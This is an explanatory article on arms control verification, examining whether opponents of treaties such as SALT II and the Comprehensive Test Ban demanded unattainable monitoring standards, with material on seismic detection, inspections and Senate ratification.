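# Unattainable verification standards as a tactic for defeating arms control treaties

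## How arms control treaties are checked and ratified

Arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, have often faced the objection that nobody could tell whether the other side was cheating. Critics charge that some objectors demand a certainty no treaty could provide in order to block agreements they dislike for other reasons.

In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) accused opponents of a nuclear test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presenting them as a fatal flaw. They wrote that the main obstacle was that several US administrations were unwilling to face the question of whether to stop developing new warheads. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group, and the article argues for one side. Judging their accusation requires knowing how states monitor one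 another and how few US senators it takes to block a treaty.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a treaty party does, and verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping the treaty. Lowenthal (1982), of the Congressional Research Service, drew this distinction for the US Congress in *The START Proposal*. He added that specialists avoid the word "verifiability" because it implies an absolute capability that nobody can attain, and instead grade their confidence from high to very low.

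Seismometers can detect a nuclear test even when the estimate of its yield (the energy released, in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT) is wrong. Seismologists estimate yield with an equation of the form M = A + B log q + bias correction, where M is the magnitude of the signal, q is the yield, A and B are constants from earlier tests, and the correction allows for the rock under the test site. Distant seismometers recorded LONGSHOT, an American nuclear test in Alaska in 1965, but a formula based on tests in Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons, compared with the announced yield of 80.

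Van der Vink and Paine explain that hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size elsewhere can look much larger. The error lay in the correction for this difference, not in the instruments. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the yield, a fixed error in the correction multiplies the estimated yield, here by 3.75. Under a treaty limit of 150 kilotons, the same recording would have indicated a violation or compliance depending on the correction used.

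SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the stages of verification. Instruments gather data, which analysts process and study. Officials then try to identify the event, usually with help from other sources and sometimes by asking the other side. Political leaders decide how much it matters and what to do about it. Judgement and politics matter more at each stage, and people agree much more easily on the evidence than on its meaning. The book's example is SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty that forbade changes of more than 5 per cent in the payload capacity of existing missiles. Available methods might well detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence.

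More sensitive monitoring can catch more violations, but it also produces more false alarms, where innocent events look like violations. Raising the threshold to screen these out means missing some real violations, so the designers of a monitoring system have to balance the two errors.

Much of the monitoring of nuclear treaties has relied on national technical means, the satellites, radars, listening posts and seismometers that a state uses without entering the other state's territory. Counting missile silos is the classic example. In 1972 SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, froze the number of silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports such agreements. Silos are large and fixed, so American analysts could count the Soviet ones in satellite photographs and compare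 the total with the limit. Lowenthal notes that the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor.

Warheads are harder to count than missiles, because no photograph shows how many a missile carries once it is in its silo. Under its counting rule, SALT II treated each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner had tested it, since the other side could observe the tests. The treaty's data base listed the American Minuteman III at seven warheads, although the United States said it had deployed the missile with three. The rule gave up some accuracy for a number both sides could check. To protect this kind of monitoring, many treaties also forbid a party to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them.

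Satellite photographs are much less useful for monitoring factories. Lowenthal points out that an outside observer can detect raw materials arriving at a missile plant and shifts changing, but cannot know what the plant makes without seeing the product leave or having someone inside. On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors work on the territory of the inspected state, can provide that information. START I, a 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, allowed inspectors to monitor missile plants from the perimeter and check the number and type of missiles coming out.

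*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider system that negotiators built in the 1980s. Each side regularly hands over data on every weapon the treaty limits. Inspectors visit declared bases at short notice to check the weapons there against the data, and they watch the destruction of weapons that must be eliminated. Some treaties add challenge inspections at places where no such weapons should be. Inspectors check only part of the data, much as auditors sample a firm's accounts, and aim for an acceptable probability of catching a false entry.

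### What inspection costs

Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying with a treaty. According to SIPRI, it is virtually impossible to design a monitoring device that does not also pick up other information. A state that proves it has exactly 100 missiles by showing where each one stands also gives its rival a list of targets. Similarly, an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to be sure it is real may learn something about how to build one.

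Disagreement over inspections has shaped treaties from early on. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests and that each side could monitor by its own means. Lowenthal wrote in 1982 that inspections to count the warheads on missiles would probably be unacceptable to Moscow and perhaps to Washington too.

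In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. He said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). A state in that position has good reason to worry about what inspectors might learn. But the reason may also have been convenient, since inspections had not resumed after the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and the Kremlin promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits anyway.

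Some of the resistance to inspectors comes from a convention about what counts as intrusive. SIPRI compares the monitored state to a homeowner whose watchers photograph his property from the air, monitor his telephone and mail, and question his visitors as they leave. In arms control, all of this would usually be called "non-intrusive" because nobody has set foot on his land.

Engineers have tried to reduce the sensitive information that inspections reveal. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, developed a measuring system with an "information barrier" that let an inspector confirm that an object had the key characteristics of weapons-grade material without seeing the sensitive data. They developed approaches only for plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues report that the project lost political momentum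 before the partners had resolved how to authenticate the equipment, so that an inspector could trust a machine whose workings he was not allowed to see.

When SIPRI surveyed the field in the mid-1980s, three treaties were at an advanced stage of negotiation but unsigned. The most common reason given for not signing, almost always by Western states, was that monitoring could not yet verify compliance adequately. Two of the three, the bans on chemical weapons and on all nuclear tests, were signed in the 1990s with elaborate provisions for inspection. These signatures don't show whether the earlier refusals were sincere. Governments with honest doubts would have signed once the provisions improved, but the Cold War had also ended by then, and governments with other motives for refusing might have lost them.

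### The Senate's part

An American president can sign a treaty but, under the Constitution, can ratify it only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty that the other 66 support, which van der Vink and Paine call a "minority veto". The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty would have failed if seven supporters had voted against it.

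Senators who cannot or do not want to defeat a treaty may still attach conditions to the resolution of ratification, the text in which the Senate gives its consent. Even the prospect of such conditions can change a president's plans. President Carter withdrew the Threshold Test Ban Treaty from the Senate. The treaty, which President Nixon had signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Carter thought it a minor step and wanted a complete ban. Supporters of a complete ban also feared that opponents would attach conditions to the threshold treaty that ruled out early agreement on one.

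Foreign parliaments can set conditions too. The Senate approved START II, a follow-on to START I, by 87 votes to 4 in 1996. The Russian parliament then required American approval of several later amendments before the treaty could take effect. The Senate never approved them, and START II never entered into force.

A treaty can also go unratified for years. The Senate consented to the Threshold Test Ban sixteen years after it was signed. The treaty still constrained both governments in the meantime, since a state that has signed a treaty, and has not said that it will not ratify, must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Both governments said they were complying. But some of the provisions for checking compliance did not take effect. The original protocol called for the two sides to exchange technical data upon ratification, including the yields of selected tests at each site,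 which would have helped to determine the correction that had been so wrong for LONGSHOT. They did not do so until June 1988. The delay therefore helped to preserve, for twelve years, an uncertainty about Soviet yields that some senators gave as their reason for concern.

Because the Senate has this power, the checks in a treaty have to satisfy people at home as well as deter the other side from cheating. SIPRI asks whether the Soviet Union demonstrated its compliance with SALT I for the US president or for the Senate. Lowenthal concluded from the Senate committee debate on SALT II that adequate verification would be crucial to later agreements for political as well as security reasons.

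A senator may have good reasons to demand strict verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) describes critics' view that, without stringent enforcement, the United States keeps agreements that others break. A senator who believes this will see weak verification as a flaw in the treaty, whatever he thinks of arms control in general.

### The agreements

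Nine agreements come up repeatedly in the argument over verification. The details below come mainly from the Arms Control Association, Mayhew and colleagues, and van der Vink and Paine.

| Signed | Agreement | What it limits | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | In force since 1963 |
| 1972 | SALT I (Interim Agreement) | Froze missile silos and capped launch tubes on submarines | Expired in 1977 |
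| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban | Limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | The Senate consented in 1990 |
| 1979 | SALT II | 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers a side | Never entered into force; Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation |
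| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons and requires the destruction of stocks | In force |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban | Bans all nuclear explosions | Not in force; the Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads a side, with no verification provisions of its own | The Senate approved it 95–0; New START took its place in 2011 |
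| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads a side, on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

New START expired without the United States replying to Russia's offer to keep the treaty's central limits informally for another year (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). President Trump called for a new treaty instead. His officials objected that New START excluded Russia's tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, and they also wanted to address China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did, though inspectors no longer check whether it does. Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reported a pledge of further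 dialogue on nuclear risks but no concrete agreement on arms control.

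## The argument and the standards of verification it depends on

The accusation that van der Vink and Paine made against opponents of a test ban contains several separate claims. In its general form, the argument that some people demand impossible verification in order to defeat treaties has four premises:

1. No feasible monitoring could meet the standard that the opponents demand.
2. The standard is stricter than security requires.
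3. Those who demand it would oppose the treaty even if monitoring met the standard.
4. The demand is what defeats the treaty.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Engineers can say a good deal about what monitoring could achieve. How much monitoring is needed for security depends on what a cheater could do with hidden weapons, which is partly a judgement about war and diplomacy. Judging what opponents would have done in other circumstances requires evidence about their motives, and establishing what defeated a treaty requires evidence about votes.

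If only some of the premises hold, the conclusion changes. If no monitoring could meet the standard but security requires that standard, opponents are right to reject the treaty, whatever their motives. If the standard is excessive but opponents would accept a treaty that met it, they are sincere but overcautious, and supporters can try to persuade them that the risk is smaller than they think. If monitoring could meet the standard, supporters can improve the treaty and see whether the opposition ends. And if the treaty would have failed anyway, because of its other terms or a crisis abroad, the demand may have been a pretext but did not change the outcome.

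The claim that opponents are insincere in demanding unattainable verification is also in tension with the claim that this demand defeats treaties. Senators who would vote against a treaty anyway do not need doubts about verification. The demand can defeat the treaty only by persuading senators who care about verification and might otherwise have voted in favour. The argument therefore fits best where a few determined opponents set the standard and some undecided senators sincerely adopt it. Proof that those opponents were insincere would not show that the senators they persuaded were insincere too.

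### Impossible demands and other obstructive tactics

An unattainable standard is one that no feasible monitoring could meet, such as certainty that no violation of any size has occurred. A strict standard may be expensive and unwelcome but still attainable. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree before 1963 on how many inspections a test ban needed, but inspectors could have carried out the number either side proposed.

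A killer amendment is a condition that someone adds to an agreement expecting it to prevent the agreement. The condition need not be impossible to meet or concern verification. For example, the Senate could have met the Russian parliament's condition for START II. Whether it was a killer amendment depends on whether the Russian deputies expected the Senate to refuse.

Onus-shifting means making a proposal that one expects the other side to refuse, so that the other side takes the blame. Allan Krass, who wrote SIPRI's 1985 book on verification, suspected the Reagan administration of something close to this. Its officials had called Soviet willingness to accept more cooperative monitoring "a litmus test of their commitment to serious limitations". Krass thought Vice President George Bush's April 1984 proposals in Geneva for a chemical weapons ban fitted the pattern, and he wrote that Moscow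 would predictably find such proposals unacceptable.

But a government may expect the other side to refuse its terms and still regard them as the minimum it can accept. Expectations about what the other side will refuse also go out of date. In the conclusion of the SIPRI book, Krass classed inspections that required states to give up significant parts of their sovereignty as "Utopian". Eight years later, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections. A politically hopeless demand may therefore become acceptable, and only one that no instrument or inspector could ever satisfy is certain to remain unattainable.

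### Adequate and effective verification

The phrase "adequately verifiable" appeared in President Nixon's instructions to his SALT negotiators. In 1977 Congress amended the law governing the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to require "adequate verification" of any agreement. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

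In the 1979 Senate hearings on SALT II, officials defined a treaty as adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance" in time for the United States to respond effectively. ACDA had also listed what adequacy depended on in a given case: how hostile the parties were, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. A treaty between friendly countries about a marginal weapon might need hardly any verification.

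Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, told the Senate that this standard put the Soviet Union in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily and would "hardly be worth the political risks involved". Cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for the United States to act. Krass explains that this reasoning assumed both sides already had so many weapons that only a large effort could change the balance. It also holds only if the smallest violation that matters is larger than the smallest one that monitoring can detect, which may depend on the treaty.

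One senator told Brown that his repeated use of "adequately" was bothersome, and asked whether Mrs Brown would be suspicious if he came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that "it would depend upon the alternative offered". As Krass points out, the question compares a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring behaviour. A husband can be completely faithful while his wife has only adequate evidence of it. Brown's answer is also relevant to treaties, because the alternative to an imperfectly monitored treaty may be no treaty, and the rival could then build what it likes without having to hide it.

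Eugene Rostow, the first director of ACDA under President Reagan, announced a stricter standard in 1981. The administration would begin with limits that mattered strategically and then design measures to verify them, instead of negotiating only about what satellites and other national technical means could detect. Effective verification, in this sense, meant provisions that would reveal real threats in time, as adequate verification required, "but also limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing".

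The standard Rostow announced was strict but not unattainable, because he did not ask for certainty. In his next sentence, which O'Neill (1991) quotes in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, he said "Ambiguity can never be eliminated" and promised only to keep it to a minimum. The standard became harder to meet when combined with Reagan's 1985 statement to Congress that his administration would accept nothing less than strict compliance with every provision of a treaty. A critic who wanted no ambiguity about any provision, however minor, was asking for more than the technology of the time could deliver. O'Neill thought this demand was an attractive slogan that opponents "could use to block worthwhile agreements". His warning is not evidence that anyone had used it that way.

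The administration also changed its requirements over time. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, took "effective" to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection. He also reported that on 24 August 1987, with an agreement on intermediate-range missiles in sight, the administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of the plants that made, repaired and stored them. It also reduced short-notice inspections from all facilities to a handful that the two sides would choose beforehand. Others used the word even more loosely. Scientific American's *Getting Out of the Starting Block* said an effective regime should deter "militarily significant acts of noncompliance", which is almost what Brown had meant by adequate.

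Reducing ambiguity is also different from improving verification. O'Neill showed this with a model in which one state decides whether to cheat, and the other sees an indicator that reads "guilty" or "innocent" and then decides whether to accuse. His original indicator reads "guilty" in 30 per cent of cases with a violation and 20 per cent of cases without one. An improved indicator reads "guilty" in 76 and 10 per cent of these cases respectively, so it detects more violations and gives fewer false alarms.

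With the payoffs that O'Neill assumed, the improved indicator cuts the chance of cheating from 53 to 12 per cent. Yet when it reads "guilty", the chance that a violation has occurred is 50 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under the original. Because the other state now cheats less often, a larger share of the alarms are false. The model shows only that a better system can leave more doubt about a suspicious event, not how often this happens in practice. Still, a senator who judges a treaty by how much ambiguity remains could prefer the worse monitoring system.

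### Krass's three schools

Krass divided American attitudes to verification into three schools, which he took from a 1983 article by Glenn Buchan in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The substantive school cares about violations that matter militarily. Brown's double bind belongs to this school, as does Gerard Smith's response when the Reagan administration accused Moscow of several violations in 1984. Smith, who had led the American delegation at SALT I, said the alleged violations had no "substantial" military significance.

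The legalistic school holds that every violation is important, even one that makes no military difference. Its members argue that a state that breaks small promises is a poor partner for the next treaty, and that letting small breaches pass weakens any later protest about large ones. This standard requires closer monitoring, which produces more false alarms. Krass complained that the school treats a treaty as a contract but forgets that American law requires proof of a breach. Krass's criticism is fair to make of the many people who insisted on the letter of the treaties while presuming that the Soviet Union would probably cheat, but someone could consistently insist on both full compliance and proof.

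The metaphysical school wants proof that no violation exists. Some of its members could find even strict compliance with part of a treaty "sinister". Krass objects that monitoring can, at least in principle, prove a violation to someone who presumes compliance, but cannot prove compliance to someone who presumes a violation. If a treaty's opponents really hold this view, the premise that no monitoring could meet their standard is true.

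Few people would call their own position metaphysical, and Krass himself argued for the substantive standard. He placed the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations between the substantive and legalistic schools, and the Reagan administration between the legalistic and metaphysical ones. His placement of Reagan is hard to reconcile with Rostow's admission that some ambiguity would always remain. In the same chapter, Krass wrote that the change from "adequate" to "effective" was little more than a semantic and symbolic device. If so, it can hardly have moved policy most of the way to an impossible standard.

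The choice between the schools depends largely on military doctrine. Smith believed that the main purpose of long-range nuclear weapons was to deter the other side from using its own. On this view, a country that can always retaliate can tolerate large changes in the balance, and small violations are unimportant. Others thought that even a modest lead in weapons could help a state coerce its rival. Paul Nitze, a prominent critic of SALT II, argued that by the supporters' reasoning, nothing matters beyond the minimum needed for deterrence, so none of the treaty's own limits are strategically significant either. Supporters who dismiss a violation as trivial therefore have to explain why the limit was worth negotiating.

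Krass concluded that arguments about verification are "very often surrogates for more fundamental disagreements" about doctrine and arms control itself. This makes it hard to show that a standard is stricter than security requires, because the two sides disagree about what security requires. It also makes a strict standard weaker evidence of bad faith, because people who believe that small advantages matter have good reason to want small violations found.

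Krass also made the accusation of bad faith. By the early 1980s, he wrote, verification had again become a "convenient whipping boy" for many whose real purpose was to challenge arms control as a whole. But he thought that both superpowers had exaggerated their concerns to influence the public or excuse a failure to agree. *Politics of verification*, an article in the *World Policy Journal*, criticised advocates on both sides within the United States. Supporters of treaties liked to claim that satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents listed many Soviet violations and described terrifying ones to come. Almost all the relevant information was secret, so the public had few facts to check either story against. The article also observed that the Reagan administration had mostly complained about unequal terms and Soviet compliance rather than inadequate monitoring.

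### Weapons that nobody has found

Krass thought one sentence from Amrom Katz summed up the metaphysical school: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Katz published a monograph on SALT and verification with the Heritage Foundation in 1979. A press article of the time, *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*, presented the sentence as his basic argument.

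The sentence is a tautology, so no search could produce evidence against it. If analysts find a concealed missile, its owner did not hide it successfully, and the sentence remains true. It also remains true if they search for ten years and find nothing.

Katz's sentence sensibly warns that analysts may not have found every weapon that exists, and that a long record of discoveries does not prove they missed little. But the sentence is equally true of a country that has hidden a thousand missiles and of one that has hidden none, so it gives no reason to think that any particular country has hidden some.

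Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is hiding missiles, and that monitoring would find any hidden missiles 83 per cent of the time. Monitoring finds nothing. If it raises no false alarms, the analyst should now put the chance at (0.2 × 0.17) / (0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8), or about 4 per cent. O'Neill recommends combining earlier expectations with the strength of new evidence in this way. But if the analyst asks only about missiles that the rival has hidden successfully, the chance of finding them is zero by definition, and the estimate stays at 20 per cent however thorough the search. To learn anything from monitoring, the analyst has to ask how likely it is to find a violation of a given kind and size.

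### How much detection is enough to deter?

A cheater has to consider the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a violation brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if the other side detects it, that detection has probability p, and that complying brings neither gain nor loss. The average result of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + L).

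The numbers in the following examples are invented. If G is 1 and L is 4, p only has to exceed 0.2, so even monitoring that detected just one violation in four would give cheating an expected loss.

Repeated cheating is riskier. If each violation has a 0.3 chance of detection, the chance of getting away with five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17, so the other side has a 0.83 chance of catching at least one. This supports Brown's reasoning, because a militarily useful programme usually takes many separate steps. But the calculation assumes that the five chances are independent. If the cheater conceals all five violations by the same method, they may all go undetected, and the chance of catching any could stay close to 0.3.

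More sensitive monitoring raises p, the probability of detecting a violation, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a system records 2,000 innocent events a year and mistakes 1 per cent of them for violations. It produces 20 false suspicions a year, even if the other side is keeping the treaty. If the other side commits five violations a year and the system catches 30 per cent of them, an average of 1.5 out of 21.5 suspicions are real, or about 7 per cent. Suppose engineers then make the system sensitive enough to catch 60 per cent of violations, but the false-alarm rate rises to 3 per cent. The system finds twice as many violations, but it also produces 60 false suspicions a year, and fewer than 5 per cent of all suspicions are real.

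For this reason O'Neill objected to describing a monitoring system only by its chance of detecting a violation. Brown had told Congress that the intelligence agencies spoke of "high confidence" when that chance was 90 to 100 per cent, "low" confidence for 10 to 50 per cent and "very low" below that. An agency could score perfectly on this scale by declaring a violation on any evidence at all, but the accusations would soon destroy the treaty.

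Krass had a different objection to this kind of arithmetic. G and L depend on how much a government values a secret advantage and how much it fears exposure, so nobody can calculate them the way seismologists calculate the probability that a given network will detect an explosion of a given size. There is also no objective answer to how large p should be. Krass notes that a state that wants assurance for itself might insist on 90 per cent, while one that wants only to deter a cheater might accept 30.

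The inequality at least shows what each demand implies about deterrence. A 30 per cent chance of detection deters a cheater that would lose more than about 2.3 times as much from exposure as it would gain from success. A 90 per cent chance is necessary only if the gain would be nine times the loss. People who agree about the instruments can therefore disagree about the treaty because they judge the Soviet leadership differently.

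How large a violation must be to matter is also a political question. In 1984 Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi, of Princeton University, proposed a standard for verifying a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Verification would be adequate if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Krass found it hard to imagine that an increase of 1 per cent a year would upset the strategic balance. But 1 per cent of the stockpile was about a tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown remarked that any president accused of calling this adequate would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*.

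### Detection without a response

Many opponents of arms control said that focusing on verification missed the point, because democracies do not punish the violations they detect. Malcolm Wallop (1983), a Republican senator from Wyoming, made this argument in *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?* Papers in the Reagan Library show that William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, recommended the article to him that October as "important conceptual background".

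Wallop drew on "After Detection – What?", a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, to explain why politicians are reluctant to announce treaty violations. They doubt that they can convince the public unless the violator confesses, and those who staked their reputations on the treaty do not want it to look like a failure. Anyone who announces a serious violation must also propose a remedy, which is likely to be expensive and frightening. There is usually a negotiation under way that an accusation might upset, and allies give one another excuses for keeping quiet. Wallop took from Iklé the example of the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who admitted that fear of losing an election had stopped him from saying that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles.

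To include this objection in the inequality, let r be the chance that detection leads to a response that imposes a loss L on the cheater, and suppose that otherwise the cheater keeps its gain. The cheater then expects a net loss only if p × r is greater than G / (G + L). With the earlier figures, where the threshold was 0.2, a one-in-four chance of a response means p must exceed 0.8. If the chance of a response is below one in five, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

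In support of the hawks' argument, Dewey wrote that Moscow had faced almost no penalty for violations such as its new SS-25 missile and its large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States had raised its complaints in the joint US–Soviet commission for such disputes, with minimal results, while Western trade and loans continued. The radar is the stronger example. According to O'Neill, even the Arms Control Association agreed that it broke the treaty limiting missile defences, whereas the case against the SS-25 depended on uncertain facts and disputed definitions. Detection does sometimes bring a response, as when the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty. But the withdrawal also released Russia from the treaty's limits, so it is unclear how much of a penalty this was.

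Wallop thought that negotiators had let verification distort the treaties, which limited the things satellites could count and left out much of what mattered. SALT I, for example, limited launchers, and the Soviet Union stayed within those limits while replacing older missiles with new ones that carried several warheads each. Wallop wanted the government to judge a proposal first by its effect on national security, and to consider whether it could be verified only if it passed that test. He did not conclude that the United States needed better monitoring, and he doubted that arms control between enemies could bring either peace or security. He might well have opposed even a treaty with excellent verification, but he stated his reasons openly in print, so they were not a pretext.

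His objection is awkward for anyone who does want stricter verification. If no response will follow, raising the chance of detection from 30 to 90 per cent achieves nothing. The best argument linking detection to response is that clearer evidence makes a response more likely. *Discriminate Deterrence*, the report of a commission that advised Reagan on long-term strategy, took this position when it called for treaties that would yield evidence "sufficiently unambiguous" for the government to decide what to do. This is a respectable reason for wanting more than Brown's standard, but Baldwin's case counts against it. By Wallop's account, Baldwin kept silent because he feared the voters, not because he lacked evidence.

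## Can a ban on very small or muffled nuclear tests be verified?

The claim that no feasible monitoring could meet the opponents' standard is strongest for the Comprehensive Test Ban. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no instrument can confirm that a country has set off none. Monitoring can detect explosions of a few kilotons, probably even when the tester tries to muffle them. Smaller explosions are harder to detect, and in 2026 the United States accused China of setting one off.

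### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. This produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves, which move the ground sideways. To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare the two kinds of wave, and also look at where the event happened and whether its waves resemble earlier recordings.

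These methods work well for fairly large events. On 27 February 2022, seismometers recorded a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

Small events are harder to identify because background noise hides part of their signal. *The Lop Nor nuclear explosion of 5 October 1993* (1993), a report from the Norwegian seismological organisation NORSAR, compared a Chinese test with earthquakes in the same province three days earlier. An earthquake and an explosion of similar magnitude differed greatly in their surface waves, which travel along the ground instead of through the Earth's interior. But the surface waves of a small aftershock were too weak to measure, so a network can detect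 an event and still be unable to tell what caused it.

The CIA made a mistake of this kind in August 1997. Sykes (2000) reconstructed the events from press reports and public data in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*. On 14 August, Russia carried out a subcritical experiment at its test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The treaty permits such experiments, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction. Two days later, a small earthquake occurred under the Kara Sea. The US government first located it using only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably tested a weapon.

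American diplomats complained to Russia in Washington and Moscow. Yet within hours of the event, the data centre of the treaty's monitoring network had located it well offshore, and within weeks seismologists in four countries had identified it as an earthquake. In November the CIA agreed that it was not nuclear, but still said that experts could not be certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. If it had been a nuclear explosion in contact with rock, its yield would have been about 50 tons.

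Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, had been on the American team that negotiated the Threshold Test Ban. His figures should be taken seriously, but he was also arguing for the Senate to approve the complete ban.

### Why the detection threshold never reaches zero

Leaving aside the correction for local rock, the equation that links an explosion's magnitude M to its yield q is M = A + B log q. If M₀ is the smallest magnitude a network can pick out from the noise, the smallest yield it can detect is

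q₀ = 10^((M₀ − A)/B).

Better instruments and more stations lower M₀, which also lowers q₀. If B is 1, lowering M₀ by one unit cuts the smallest detectable yield to a tenth. But q₀ is always greater than zero, so some explosions will be too small for the network to detect.

The threshold also varies from place to place. The treaty's International Monitoring System has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Its seismic stations were designed to detect events of magnitude 4 anywhere in the world. Sykes estimated that magnitude 4 corresponds to an explosion of 200 to 500 tons in hard rock where seismic waves travel well, as in much of Russia and in North Korea, and 800 tons to a few kilotons where they travel badly. When he wrote, events well below magnitude 4 could already be detected in most of the northern hemisphere.

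The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network. CTBTO (2026) gave the network's present capability as about 500 tons, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detects much smaller events, but often cannot identify them.

Monitoring is most sensitive at old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. In a 2020 report, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, thought that this method might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less (cited in Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

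James Woolsey, President Clinton's first director of central intelligence, was therefore right that nobody can verify "the zero level", and no monitoring can satisfy a demand for proof of it. But the zero standard came from Clinton rather than the treaty's opponents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, he first considered a treaty that would allow low-yield tests, then chose a complete ban in 1995. That choice made full compliance with the treaty's central rule impossible to verify, but a treaty that banned only the tests the network could detect would have made small tests legal.

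There is some dispute about what zero means. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, say that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test. A panel of senior figures advising CTBTO (2019) insisted that all the signatories share the zero-yield reading. Even if everyone agreed on the definition, violations would still be hard to detect. Sykes points out that past nuclear tests and subcritical experiments both took place underground and used much of the same equipment. A satellite photograph of the preparations may not show which is under way, and seismometers can only set an upper limit on the yield.

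A U.S. presidential directive had set the more modest goal of being able to identify "evasively conducted" explosions of a few kilotons across broad areas of the world. Whether monitoring can meet that goal depends mostly on how well a tester can hide an explosion.

### Teller, Latter and the big hole

An explosion in contact with rock vaporises or permanently deforms the rock around it and sends out seismic waves. Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken these waves. If the cavity is big enough, most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside, and the walls flex without breaking. The decoupling factor is how many times weaker the signal becomes. A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log 70, or about 1.85.

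The idea came up just as scientists seemed to have settled the question of verification. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. They proposed a network of 160 to 170 manned stations on land and ten ships, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. They thought this network, with on-site inspection, could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons. Formal negotiations opened that October.

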